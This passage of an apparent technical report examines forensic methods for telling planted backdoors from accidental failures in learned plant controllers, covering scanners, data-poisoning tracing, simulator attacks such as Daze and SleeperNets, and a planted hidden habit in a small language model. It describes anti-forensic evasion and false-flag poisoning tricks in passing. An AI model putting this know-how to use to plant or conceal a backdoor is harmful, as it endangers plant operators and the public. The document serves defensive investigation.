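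Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on nine combinations of task and attack, with five poisoned and five clean policies for each. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and drop with missed backdoors and false alarms. BIRD scored 1.000 on a cooperative combat game, 0.909 on the Atari game Qbert and 0.667 in a contest between two simulated humanoids. A scanner that flagged all ten policies would also score 0.667. If the Qbert score comes from a single pass over the ten policies, BIRD caught every backdoor and flagged one clean policy.

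Chen and colleagues state that the clean policies were all well trained, with nearly the best possible rewards. This matters because BIRD tests for a large gap between expected and actual reward, which a policy trained only on operating logs can acquire by accident, as an earlier section explained. A clean but undertrained controller could therefore fail BIRD's test for much the same reason that it failed in the plant. This inference is a serious objection to using BIRD on such a controller without first testing BIRD on similar clean ones.

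*PolicyCleanse*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, looks for triggers in games between two simulated robots, where an opponent's movements can set off a backdoor in the target controller. The method trains an opponent whose reward is the opposite of the target's. This opponent moves for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, then stands still for another 50 while the program records the target's performance. If the target keeps failing while the opponent stands still, PolicyCleanse treats the opponent's earlier movements as a possible trigger.

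The waiting period makes the test more selective than a search for any opponent that wins. The Go experiments showed that an opponent trained to beat an excellent program can do so even when nobody has poisoned the program. Guo and colleagues also report that the triggers they found were not natural weaknesses of that kind. Their work therefore comes closer than the other policy scanners to determining whether a failure was planted. However, their main tests used ordinary benign agents and did not select any for a known rare-state failure.

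A plant has no opponent, but investigators could adapt the idea by applying a brief disturbance, such as a surge of water, and then returning all the inputs to normal. A policy that continued to act dangerously might have a backdoor that uses its memory. The surge might also have left it in an unfamiliar state, so the investigators would need to check that the plant itself had recovered.

### Detectors that watch a running policy

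Other tools monitor a policy for unusual behaviour while it operates. The 2024 paper on the neural activation space, mentioned earlier for its in-distribution triggers, describes one that monitors the network's neuron activity. *BehaviorGuard* credits this approach with detecting subtly hidden triggers, but not with stopping the actions that follow. A rare state might also produce unusual activity, simply because such states were rare in training.

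*BehaviorGuard* itself monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its possible actions. For each step t, it calculates a drift score:

BDS_t = ½ Σ ((p_{t,k} − μ_k) / (σ_k + ε))²

Here p_{t,k} is the probability of action k, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score rises when the policy's action probabilities move away from their usual pattern. The detector combines the average score with a count of rare values and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs, so about one clean run in twenty would also trigger it.

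The paper acknowledges that the detector may need recalibration when conditions change. This is a significant limitation for a plant, because a rare state is by definition a change from normal conditions. The paper's method of suppressing backdoors is riskier still. After five unusual steps in a row, it replaces the policy's action about half the time with one that was typical at the same point in clean runs. On the hottest afternoon of the year, a cooling plant may need an unusually large flow of water, so a typical command could be dangerous.

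*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) measures unfamiliarity more directly. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes of the policy's normal operation. The model is more uncertain about combinations of state and action that do not resemble those episodes, and PolicyGuard uses this uncertainty as its measure of suspicion.

The uncertainty score cannot separate a backdoor from a rare-state failure. Guo and Huang give an upper limit on the uncertainty that falls as the number of similar clean examples grows, approaching zero for common states. If there are no similar examples, the limit is no lower than it was before the model saw any data. A clean policy in a rare state can therefore get a high score for the same reason as a poisoned policy that has met its trigger. Guo and Huang write that the score "naturally increases for rare or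 anomalous behaviors".

PolicyGuard has an advantage over scanners that search the network when the backdoor is in the surrounding code. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors written as a simple "if" statement that switches to a second, harmful policy when the trigger appears. Methods that searched for triggers did no better than chance, while PolicyGuard worked about as well as before. Checking the code against a trusted original, as the previous section recommended, could also expose such a backdoor if someone added it after release.

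The table compares the published tests. AUC and AUROC are two names for the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered example higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Tasks | Clean examples | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (Chen and colleagues) | Atari games, robot contests, a team combat game | Five well-trained policies per scenario | F1 of 0.667 to 1.000 on the three tasks above |
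| PolicyCleanse (Guo and colleagues) | Two-player robot contests | 50 benign agents for each type of agent and game | 100% accuracy with several random starting conditions; about 80% with only one in three of the games |
| *BehaviorGuard* | Atari games, robot contests, team games | Normal runs of clean policies | AUC above 0.90 on the Atari games |
| PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang) | Three Atari games and four robot contests | Steps from normal play | Average AUROC of 0.856 and 0.859 for two kinds of attack |

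On a newer attack, PolicyGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps and missed 20–25% of triggered ones. At that false-alarm rate, a controller that acts once a second would produce more than 8,000 false alarms a day.

### The missing test

The main experiments behind all four methods use competent policies or steps from normal play as their clean examples. None includes a group of clean policies that fail dangerously in rare states. The published error rates therefore measure how well the methods distinguish poisoned policies from sound ones. An investigator already knows that the controller is unsound and needs to determine whether it was poisoned or badly trained.

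Some of the samples are also small. A scanner that raised no false alarms on five clean policies could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 50 clean policies, the limit is about 6%. Neither limit applies to undertrained policies unless the sample includes them.

Investigators could run the missing test if they had trustworthy training materials. They would train several clean copies of the controller, use a guided search to find rare states in which those copies fail, and then scan the copies. If the scanner flagged them as readily as it flagged the controller from the plant, its result would not help distinguish sabotage from accident. If it flagged none of 20 failing copies, the result from the plant's controller would be worth taking seriously, although the scanner's false-alarm rate on such copies could still be about 14%.

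### What investigators can say after a scan

A positive scan is evidence that the network has a weakness that a particular change in its inputs can exploit. Before connecting that weakness to the accident, investigators should compare the trigger the scanner found with the readings in the plant's log. If the scanner finds that the tank's policy responds to an impossible temperature of −40°C, the weakness may be real, but it would not explain a failure at 68°C.

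Suppose instead that the scanner recovers the same box of levels, flows and temperatures that the map revealed, and finds nothing similar in clean copies. The investigators could then say that the failed controller differs from what its stated training normally produces. They would have good reason to look for altered data, rewards or simulator code, or for a change made after training. They could not yet call the failure sabotage, because an honest mistake that affected only this controller would give the same result.

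A negative scan supports an even weaker conclusion, that one scanner, with its own assumptions about what triggers look like, did not find a backdoor. On the second-round polygon models, the combination of ABS and EX-RAY passed 97% of the clean models but also 28% of the poisoned ones. A pass was therefore modest evidence that a model had no backdoor with that kind of trigger. It would be no evidence against the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed to defeat efficient tests.

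If investigators can reproduce a failure, they already know one set of readings that makes the tank's policy open the valve fully when it should not. A scanner that finds nothing has missed that weakness, whether planted or natural, so its result is no evidence that the weakness was accidental. A scanner like EX-RAY, which finds the weakness and then classifies it as natural, provides more useful evidence, but only if it has already proved reliable on controllers of the same kind.

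## Did the failure come from the data, the simulator or chance?

A network can end up with the same weakness whether or not its training was poisoned, so investigators also have to examine the training. If they have the training log, they can count how often the policy met conditions like those of the failure and try to trace the bad command to particular training samples. The most direct test is to retrain the controller with one factor changed and see whether the failure returns. Nobody is known to have run all these tests on a failed plant controller, so their use on the tank is an inference from work on image classifiers, simulated vehicles and robots, and a language model.

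### How often did training pass near the failing state?

The visit count is the number of training steps in which the policy's readings fell inside the failing region. For the tank, investigators would count every step with a level between 3.0 and 3.2 metres, a flow between 38 and 42 litres a second and a temperature between 66 and 70°C.

A rare natural state and a planted trigger can appear in training at very different rates. Suppose that training lasted 100 million steps. A natural state with a probability of one in a million per step would appear about 100 times. Rathbun and colleagues inserted the trigger in 0.3% of steps when they used Daze, their simulator attack, on four Atari games. At that rate, the trigger would appear 300,000 times.

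The number of separate times a controller enters a condition matters, as well as the total steps it spends there. A controller that acts once a second spends 600 steps in a condition that lasts ten minutes. If that condition takes up one step in a million on average, a run of 100 million steps has an 85% chance of missing it. In Daze, by contrast, the simulator inserts each trigger at random for a single step. Real water in a tank doesn't jump to 68°C for one second and then return to its earlier temperature.

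Honest engineers can also produce a high count by giving the policy extra practice in a rare state. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car on a route where a pedestrian stepped out in 80% of training episodes, far more often than on most real drives. If engineers did the same for the tank, the training settings should list the extra practice, and visits to the rare state should last as long as the condition naturally would. Extra practice would also normally cover a wide range of levels and flows, so a count that rises only in the small box where the policy later failed would still need an explanation.

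The rewards and next states recorded at each visit help investigators interpret the count. The table shows what they might find after steps inside the box in which the policy fully opened the valve.

| Visits | Recorded reward | Recorded next states | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or none | Too few to judge | Too few to judge | Undertraining, or a change to the finished policy |
| Many | Differs from what the original reward code gives | Match the real plant | Someone or something altered the rewards |
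| Many | Matches the code and is high | The basin overflows | The reward code does not penalise an overflow |
| Many | Matches the code and is high | The basin stays safe, although the real one would overflow | The simulator is wrong |
| Many | Matches the code and is low | The basin overflows | Training taught the right lesson, so the fault is probably in the learning software or came later |

Knowing what chose each action also helps. Irfan and colleagues' log records whether the learner or a rule-based teacher chose it, along with the episode, the step and any safety event. A similar entry for the tank would show whether the commands to open the valve came from the policy's own trials or from operators' records. If they came from operators' records, that would be a reason to ask the operators about cleaning.

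### Tracing a wrong answer to its training data

A long log may contain thousands of entries near the failing state, and entries elsewhere may also have contributed to the bad command. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-developed method for finding the responsible entries. The method works on classifiers and starts from one wrong answer, the trained network and the full training data.

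Shan and colleagues' method looks for groups of poisoned training samples. They argue that a poisoning attack needs many samples acting together, so each one contributes too little to measure reliably. They also tried estimating each sample's effect separately with influence functions, a standard mathematical approximation. On a simple attack, less than 69% of the samples this flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found less than 69% of the poisoned samples (recall). On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

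The first step is to divide the training samples into two groups. For each sample, the program calculates how the network's last layer would have to change for the network to give every possible answer equal probability on that sample. This approximates never having learned from it. Poisoned samples tend to need similar changes, so a standard clustering algorithm can group the samples by these changes.

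The program then tests whether either group is innocent, by making the network forget it. Retraining without the group would be slow, so the program adjusts the existing network until it gives equal probabilities on that group while still answering correctly on the rest. Shan and colleagues call this functional unlearning. They treat the group as innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where x is the input that caused the failure, y is the wrong answer, F is the original network and F⁻ is the network after unlearning. The loss ℓ is small when a network gives the wrong answer confidently. The condition therefore means that the network is at least as confident in its mistake without the group as it was with it.

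In one attack, the original loss averaged 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the network forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. The program prunes the innocent group, divides the remaining samples again and repeats the test until it can remove nothing more, which leaves the suspect samples. The simpler attacks took no more than four rounds, while one subtler attack took about eleven.

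Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with images and one with malware, and ran the method 1,000 times on each. The lowest average precision was 98.4% and the lowest average recall was 96.8%. The poisoned samples that the method missed seem to have had little effect. In one attack, leaving them out of the training data lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equally large random set of poisoned samples.

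They also tested anti-forensic tricks, in which the attacker knows the method and tries to defeat it. The attacker could make poisoned samples resemble clean ones, fill the gap between the groups with harmless samples, split the poison into two groups, or put two triggers in one input. In their detailed results, the harmless filler reduced precision the most, from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack then worked only 21% of the time. Splitting the poison hardly weakened the attack but failed to hide the poison.

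### Can the method recognise an accident?

An investigator also needs to know what the method does when nobody poisoned the data. Shan and colleagues expect an ordinary mistake to depend on fine details of the network, so making the network forget any large part of the data should change the mistake. If the method can't prune either group in the first round, it reports that the failure was not a poisoning. They tested this on 100 ordinary mistakes for each of five datasets, and on mistakes caused by four kinds of attack that alter only the input. The method never reported poisoning. Since none of the 500 ordinary mistakes produced a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for such mistakes is probably below about 0.6%.

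This is encouraging for failures caused by undertraining, although the tests did not select any rare states. It is much less reassuring for honest mistakes in the data. If the tank's policy learned to open the valve from unlabelled cleaning records, making it forget those records should remove the behaviour, just as forgetting false entries would. The method would probably flag the cleaning records as poison, which would be wrong even though they caused the failure.

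The method would also need changes to work on the tank. A classifier can indicate ignorance by giving all its answers equal probability, but a policy that outputs one valve position has no equivalent output. Shan and colleagues also assume that the attacker can alter up to half of the training data but nothing else in training. That assumption could fit a controller trained on operating logs, but it excludes tampering with the reward code, the simulator or the finished network.

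Unlearning one group of data at a time has another weakness when several organisations supply data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in an idealised setting, this kind of tracing can fail badly if the same poison appears in only two owners' datasets. If investigators remove one owner's data, the other's copies preserve the behaviour, so both owners can look innocent. *UTrace* adds that the approximate unlearning in *Poison Forensics* differs considerably from real retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

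UTrace instead compares gradients, the parameter changes that a sample would cause. It flags a data owner if some of their samples would push the network strongly towards the observed mistake, whether or not anyone else supplied similar samples. The system can store compressed gradients during training, so investigators can use it even after the owners have deleted their data.

### Forensics for shared models and single triggers

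Several plants might use federated learning to train a controller together without pooling their logs. Each plant (a client) trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, which traces a misclassified input to the clients responsible. Jia and colleagues prove that it can separate malicious clients from benign ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five benchmark datasets, including against attackers who adapted to it. For a group of plants, FLForensics would identify a site rather than a log entry. It might also flag an honest site with an unusual cleaning procedure, so somebody would have to examine the site's data before accusing it.

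*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) works on the failing inputs and does not trace training data. It takes a few images that probably contain a trigger and separates each into a clean image and the trigger. It then groups similar triggers and uses each group to build a scanner for other models. With ten attack images per attack type, the scanners were about 90% accurate on models not used to build them. If an attacker hit one plant with an artificial trigger, a similar tool might help the plant's owner check controllers elsewhere.

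BEAGLE assumes that the inputs are attacks, so it cannot establish that an attack caused a failure. It would also have trouble with an in-distribution trigger. Removing a sticker from an image leaves a clean version, but the tank's readings may all be true, leaving no separate trigger to remove.

Investigators who have confirmed a few false entries still have to find the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares the remaining training images with a small set that an expert has already marked as clean or poisoned. Against three attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues also cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of subtly altered images, so reading a plant's logs by eye may not be a reliable substitute.

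### When the policy creates its own data

All these methods start from a fixed training set, but in most reinforcement learning the policy's own actions produce the data. If one bad sample makes the policy open a valve slightly more often, later data will contain more open valves. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that a question with one answer for a fixed dataset then becomes two questions. Investigators can ask what the policy would have learned from the same log without the sample, or what would have happened if they had removed the sample and let training continue from there.

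D'BEAST answers the first question exactly, for a simple kind of agent. The simulated car learns a table of action values, and each training step changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, and the other symbols are defined as before. Anyone with the starting table, the logged steps and the step sizes can repeat the calculation and get the same final table. Irfan and colleagues repeated the calculation without "bad experiences", meaning steps in which the car collided, left the road or broke another safety rule. In a second version, they kept those steps but removed the penalties.

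On the full driving task, the original agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, while both edited agents failed from all 40. For each of 47 decisions made shortly before the edited agents failed, the researchers searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would make the original agent choose the failing action too. They found such a group for 46 of the decisions, and it usually contained only one experience.

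In one case, the agent preferred to brake and turn left rather than drive straight. The preference depended on a single training episode, number 435, in which driving straight had taken the car off the road. Removing the whole episode step made the agent drive straight, but it still narrowly preferred to brake when only the step's penalty was removed.

Investigators could use the same distinction on the tank. They would first replay its log, replacing every suspicious reward with the value from the original reward code. If the bad command disappeared, the rewards would be the likely cause. If it disappeared only when they removed those steps entirely, they would examine the recorded next states, and therefore the simulator. This test would be exact only for a controller that learned a table, and most learned controllers use neural networks. Irfan and colleagues also trained each stage only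 once, and they warn that editing a log does not show how retraining would have changed the agent's later choices.

For neural networks, the effect of a sample has to be estimated. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced data attribution for this kind of learning, but it considers only the most recent batch of experience. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, show why that can mislead. In a simulated moon landing, some samples that looked harmful in the short term helped the agent in the long run. They define a sample's influence as

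f(θ without the sample) − f(θ)

where θ is the final set of parameters and f measures the behaviour of interest. Their method estimates this difference by following the effect of the sample through later training rounds.

The estimates are still weak. Liu and colleagues compared them with the results of actual retraining on two simulated robots, over two consecutive training rounds. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match. An older method scored 0.06 and 0.14. Estimates this rough might help investigators decide which log entries to read first, but they are poor grounds for accusing a supplier.

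A planted behaviour gives a stricter test because the researcher knows the cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a hidden habit in a small language model. When a prompt contained one made-up word, the model was supposed to reply with another. Nautiyal then tried several ways of finding the responsible training steps from their gradients. These methods did four to five times better than chance, but on two of three seeds, ranking the steps by gradient size alone did as well or better. That ranking contains no information about the habit, so most of the methods' apparent success did not come from recognising the habit.

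Retraining gave much clearer evidence. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal removed the responses that had received the hidden bonus and trained again. The share of test prompts that set off the habit fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Removing an equal number of other responses made no difference on any seed.

One of those retrained models still showed the habit on about 65% of the test prompts. A short round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning had taught it the association, and Nautiyal had left that round in place. An investigator who removes one source of a behaviour may see it weaken but persist because another source remains.

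### Retraining with one ingredient changed

In the retraining test, investigators train the controller again with a suspect ingredient replaced by one they trust. They first change only the random seed, to find out how often the original ingredients produce the failure. They then replace the data, the reward code and the simulator one at a time, training with many seeds each time.

"Data" here means whatever the owner supplied before training began, such as operating logs, demonstrations or a downloaded starting policy. A controller trained in a simulator generates the rest of its data there, so replacing the simulator or the reward code would reveal a fault in that data.

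The table gives the results that each explanation predicts. A "fault" can be an accident or deliberate tampering.

| Explanation | New seeds only | Trusted data | Trusted reward code | Trusted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in training | Returns in some copies | Returns in some copies | Returns in some copies | Returns in some copies |
| Undertraining | Often returns, with varying commands | Stops if the new data cover the state | Often returns | Stops if the new simulator produces the state more often |
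| Fault in the data | Returns in most copies | Stops | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies |
| Fault in the reward code | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies | Stops | Returns in most copies |
| Fault in the simulator | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies | Stops |
| Change after training | Does not return | Does not return | Does not return | Does not return |
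| Fault in the learning software | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies | Returns in most copies |

Suppose that the tank's valve opens wrongly in 17 of 20 copies trained with the original ingredients. With trusted data it does so in 18 of 20, with trusted reward code in 16, and with a trusted simulator in one. The simulator is then the obvious suspect. (A later section turns counts like these into probabilities.)

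A single run for each ingredient could easily mislead. Nautiyal planted the same habit three times, changing only the seed, and it appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. If each run had also used a different simulator, an investigator could have blamed the simulators for a difference that came from chance.

A replacement can also change more than the suspected fault. If the trusted simulator produces the tank's failing state ten times as often as the original did, the policy gets more practice in that state, which might remove the failure even if the original simulator was accurate. Investigators should therefore make both simulators produce the state equally often. For data, they can follow Nautiyal, who removed an equal number of other responses for comparison. If investigators delete 5,000 suspicious log entries, they should also train some copies with 5,000 ordinary entries deleted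 instead.

Replacing one ingredient at a time will miss a failure that has two independent causes. For example, the operating logs and the reward code might each train the policy to open the valve. The policy would then still open the valve whichever one investigators replaced, and the results would look like a fault in the learning software. Investigators can avoid this problem by first training copies entirely from trusted ingredients, then putting back one suspect ingredient at a time. The failure should return when they add either the logs or the reward code.

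A fault can also carry over from earlier training. Irfan and colleagues trained their car in six stages, each starting from what the agent had learned in the one before. An investigator who replaced only the last stage's ingredients would keep any fault from the first five. Malware on the training computer can cause the failure too, so the machine's software is another ingredient to put back.

The basic test requires 80 training runs, with 20 seeds for each of four combinations of original and replaced ingredients. That would be practical for a controller that trains in an hour, but probably not for one that takes weeks. For the slower controller, it makes sense to do the quicker checks of the log first, then use retraining to test the explanation they best support.

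### Comparing the simulator with the plant

If retraining suggests the simulator is at fault, or costs too much to try, investigators can check the simulator directly. They take logged training steps from the failing region, give the same states and commands to a simulator they trust, and compare its next states with the logged ones. The trusted simulator should come from a separate team and share as little code as possible with the original. If both use the same wrong table of pipe sizes, their next states will match even though the real plant behaves differently.

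In the tank example, suppose the fully open valve releases 120 litres a second into a basin with a floor area of 20 square metres, and the basin can drain 60 litres a second. The water should then rise 3 millimetres a second, or 18 centimetres a minute. If the training log shows the water level staying constant, the simulated basin must be draining twice as fast as the real one.

The plant's own measurements are the final check, but most plants have few from rare states. The failure provides one set. Investigators can start the training simulator from the readings at the moment the valve opened, apply the logged commands and see whether the simulated basin overflows. Commissioning tests or earlier upsets may provide other measurements. A careful experiment on the real tank could also measure how fast the basin drains without recreating the whole failure.

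A malicious simulator can still pass these physical checks. With Daze, every movement of the simulated water could be physically correct for the valve's actual position, even though the policy had selected a different position.

Investigators therefore need to compare commanded and executed actions. If the simulator doesn't report the executed action, they can often work it out from the logged states. If 40 litres a second flow into a tank and 120 flow out, its water level should fall by 8 millimetres a second. If the logged level falls at this rate in a step where the policy commanded the valve to stay a third open, something other than the policy opened the valve further.

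Investigators could find such a mismatch without checking every step, even though mismatches may be rare. In the Atari experiments, Daze replaced the agent's actions with random ones in at most 0.23% of steps. At that rate, a random sample of 2,000 steps would have about a 99% chance of containing at least one replaced action. A plant simulator with random disturbances would be harder to check, because its next states never match the prediction exactly.

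The pattern of mismatches reveals more than their number. In the robot simulations, Rathbun and colleagues set Daze to impose random actions for a number of steps equal to eight times the agent's error, rounded up. An action that missed the target by 0.5 would therefore lead to four random steps. Investigators could group the mismatches by the policy's preceding command and check whether they last longer after some commands than others. The command followed by no random steps would be the attacker's target. Non-malicious random disturbances should last equally long whatever the policy does. No one is known to have tried this test, and an attacker could obscure the pattern by varying the length at random.

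The log for these comparisons must come from outside the suspect simulator, because a malicious simulator could falsify its own log to show that it had executed every command as sent. The owner's training program can record each command it sends and each observation it receives, and in many systems it also calculates the rewards. A false log inside the simulator would then not match the owner's.

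It is also useful to keep a copy of the data at the point where the policy learns from it. SleeperNets alters rewards only after an episode ends, so the record of what passed between the simulator and the training program would still look normal. Investigators could find the changed rewards by comparing that record with the samples used in learning.

### From a faulty ingredient to a deliberate act

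These tests can locate a fault in the data or simulator, but they cannot show whether it was deliberate, because the result of training depends on what the data and code contain, not on why they were written that way. A simulated basin that drains too fast has the same effect on the controller whether an engineer mistyped the drain rate or a saboteur changed it.

A few findings would be harder to explain innocently. For example, random commands that depend on how the policy responded to one particular observation serve no obvious engineering purpose. An engineer might have left a fault-injection test switched on, but there would be no reason for such a test to favour one valve position. An investigator still could not tell from the pattern who put it there.

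Attackers can also exploit the tests. Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts a failure so that tracing leads to an innocent data supplier. They recommend reliable records of the data's origin and a human check before anyone acts on the result. For the tank, an attacker who knew about the cleaning records could make the policy open the valve by forging readings of 3.1 metres, 40 litres a second and 68°C. The tests would correctly trace the command to the cleaning records, and the company that supplied them might take the blame. Investigators would have a good chance of discovering the forgery if they first compared the readings with independent instruments.

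## Which records of training would separate the explanations?

The tests in the previous section depend on materials from the original training run. By the time a controller fails, its supplier may have replaced the simulator, deleted the logs or gone out of business. An owner who wants to be able to explain a future failure must therefore decide, before training begins, what to keep.

Operating logs cannot replace training records, because they contain only the readings that the finished policy received in the plant and the commands it issued. Training records contain the materials and events that produced the policy. A perfect operating log of the tank would show that the valve opened fully at 3.1 metres, 40 litres a second and 68°C, but not whether the policy had practised in that state 300,000 times or never. The two kinds of record overlap only when a controller learns from its own plant.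 The cooling-valve controller in the first section, for example, retrains every night on the building's data, so deleting its operating log also deletes training data.

### What each record can settle

The table lists twelve records and, for each, the explanations that investigators would struggle to tell apart without it. The entries are inferences from the tests described in earlier sections.

| Record | Question it answers | What investigators cannot separate without it |
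|---|---|---|
| Source and edit history of logged data | Where did each entry come from, and who changed it? | Forged entries and honest ones, such as unlabelled cleaning |
| Simulator build and source code | How did the simulated plant behave in the failing state, and did it carry out the policy's commands? | Simulator error, a sabotaged simulator and a change made after training |
| Reward code | What reward should each step have received? | Altered rewards and a reward that left out the hazard |
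| Randomization settings | How often should rare states and random disturbances have appeared? | A planted trigger and extra practice that engineers added |
| Random seeds | Can anyone repeat the run? | An unlucky run and a change made after training |
| Order of samples | What had the policy learned from before the bad command appeared? | A fault in the data and an accident of the order in which the policy met them |
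| Observations, actions, rewards and next states | How often did the policy meet the failing state, and what happened there? | Undertraining, simulator error and poisoning |
| Intermediate models | When did the bad command first appear? | A weakness present from early on and a change partway through training |
| Evaluation results | Did the policy pass a test in or near the failing state before release? | A weakness present at release and one that arose later |
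| Fine-tuning at the site | Did further training at the plant change the policy? | A fault in the supplier's training and a fault in the site's |
| Access and change logs | Who changed the data, code or model, and when? | Sabotage and an honest mistake, whichever ingredient caused the failure |
| Hash of the released policy | Is the plant running the policy that the supplier released? | A fault in training and a change to the finished policy |

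Some records are much more useful together. If the training log shows a reward of +5 each time the policy flooded the basin, investigators need the original reward code to tell whether someone altered the rewards or the engineers never penalised an overflow.

The simulator is particularly easy to lose because engineers keep improving it. Suppose the supplier corrected the basin's drain rate two years ago and kept only the corrected version, and policies trained in that version leave the valve a third open. The old simulator may have caused the failure, or somebody may have changed the policy after training. Retraining cannot show which without the old simulator.

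The supplier should keep both the source code and the build, which is the program that ran. A saboteur could put a malicious change in the build alone, where inspecting the source code would not reveal it. Investigators could check for this by recompiling the source code and comparing the result with the build.

Models saved during training can help date a fault. Investigators would give each one the tank readings on which the controller fails. If the first 40 models leave the valve a third open and the 41st opens it fully, they can concentrate on the training between the 40th and 41st and on who had access at the time. A sudden change isn't proof of tampering, since a policy's behaviour can also shift abruptly in an honest run.

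A recorded seed can help reveal tampering as well as repeat the run. In the hidden backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, the attacker rigs only the network's fixed random numbers. If the supplier recorded the seed and used a standard public random-number generator, anyone can regenerate those numbers and compare them with the ones in the network. A mismatch would be good evidence that the network's numbers did not come from the recorded seed.

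Investigators can recreate some missing records. They can repeat an evaluation if they have the released policy and a trustworthy simulator, and they can often recover the order of samples from the seeds. But they cannot recreate an access log or the edit history of a data file, which are usually the best evidence of who made a change.

### How much space a training log needs

Suppose that the tank's policy takes 35 readings, although only three of them matter much, and controls one valve. Each training step then has 35 readings, one command, one reward and the 35 readings that follow, or 72 numbers. At four bytes each, a billion steps take

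10⁹ × 72 × 4 bytes = 288 GB

before compression. One ordinary disk can hold that, and if the training lasts a week, the program has to write only about half a megabyte a second. The readings that end one step usually begin the next, so storing them once would reduce the total to about 148 GB.

Camera images would make the log much larger. A small image of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes about 7 kilobytes, so a billion of them would fill about 7,000 gigabytes.

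Intermediate models take little space by comparison. A policy with a million parameters occupies 4 MB. Resuming training from a saved copy also requires the training algorithm's internal state, which for the widely used Adam method adds two numbers per parameter. A thousand such copies therefore take about 12 GB.

An alternative to the full log is to keep every step from a random 1% of episodes, which takes only about 2.9 GB. This sample is more than enough to detect a trigger that appears often. At the rate Rathbun and colleagues used on Atari games, a billion steps would include three million triggered steps, about 30,000 of them in the sample.

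The 1% sample would be much less useful for tracing a rare cause. In the driving experiment by Irfan and colleagues, a decision often depended on a single bad experience, and the sample has a 99% chance of missing any particular one. If an attacker poisoned 100 episodes, the sample would miss all of them 37% of the time. An attacker who knew in advance which episodes the owner would keep could poison only the others, so the owner has to choose them unpredictably.

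Running counts could fill part of this gap. The training program would divide the range of each reading into 20 intervals and count the visits to every combination of intervals for any three readings. There are 6,545 ways to choose three readings from 35, each with 8,000 combinations of intervals, so the counts would take about 210 MB. They would give a good estimate of how often training entered the tank's failing region, even though nobody knew beforehand that level, flow and temperature would matter. They would not record the rewards or what happened after each visit.

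The option that takes the least storage is to record no training steps. The owner saves the seeds, code, settings and supplied data, and engineers regenerate the whole run if they need it. This works only if the computer repeats every calculation exactly, which is hard to ensure because computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. In the common four-byte format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and parallel simulations may finish in a different order. Once a tiny difference changes one action, the policy's later training data changes too, and the two runs diverge.

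If engineers try to regenerate the policy and get a different one, the cause could therefore be rounding, or it could be malware on the original training computer, which the saved ingredients would not include. Intermediate models help distinguish the two, because engineers can resume from one saved model, train as far as the next, and compare the result with the saved copy. With a thousand copies, each check covers only a million steps, so rounding differences have less time to grow. A stretch of training where the result differs from the saved copy far more than in neighbouring stretches would deserve a closer look.

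Some algorithms learn repeatedly from a store of recent steps, called a replay buffer, and cannot resume training properly without it. If the buffer holds a million steps, saving it with each of the thousand models would take 288 GB. The owner might as well keep the full log, since engineers can rebuild the buffer from it.

Keeping more records also gives attackers more to steal. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance by the US cybersecurity agency and security bodies in seven countries, warns that attackers can use centralized operating data to plan more targeted physical damage. A training log could help them even more, because they could use the policy's early failures to search for weaknesses in the finished version, as Uesato and colleagues did. An owner who keeps a full log should encrypt it and store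 it away from the plant's network.

### A minimum set and a fuller set

The two sets below are original proposals, based on the tests and storage costs above, and do not come from any standard. The minimum set gives priority to records that nobody could recreate later:

- the released policy and its hash, with every version that the site trained further
- the data supplied for training, with their source and edit history
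- the exact simulator, reward code and learning software, with all settings and seeds
- access and change logs for these materials and for the training computers
- 100 intermediate models, spaced evenly through training
- evaluation results, including which states the tests covered
- running counts, and every step from a random 1% of episodes

For the billion-step run, the intermediate models, counts and sampled steps take a little over 4 GB. The software and supplied data could easily take more, but the supplier has to store them during training anyway.

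The program should copy the sampled steps when the policy learns from them, because SleeperNets changes rewards after an episode ends. The sample would then contain up to about 5,000 poisoned steps at the poisoning rates in the published SleeperNets tests. Investigators with the minimum set of records could also check the released file, run the retraining test, and date the first appearance of the bad command to within 10 million steps. They probably could not trace the command to a particular sample.

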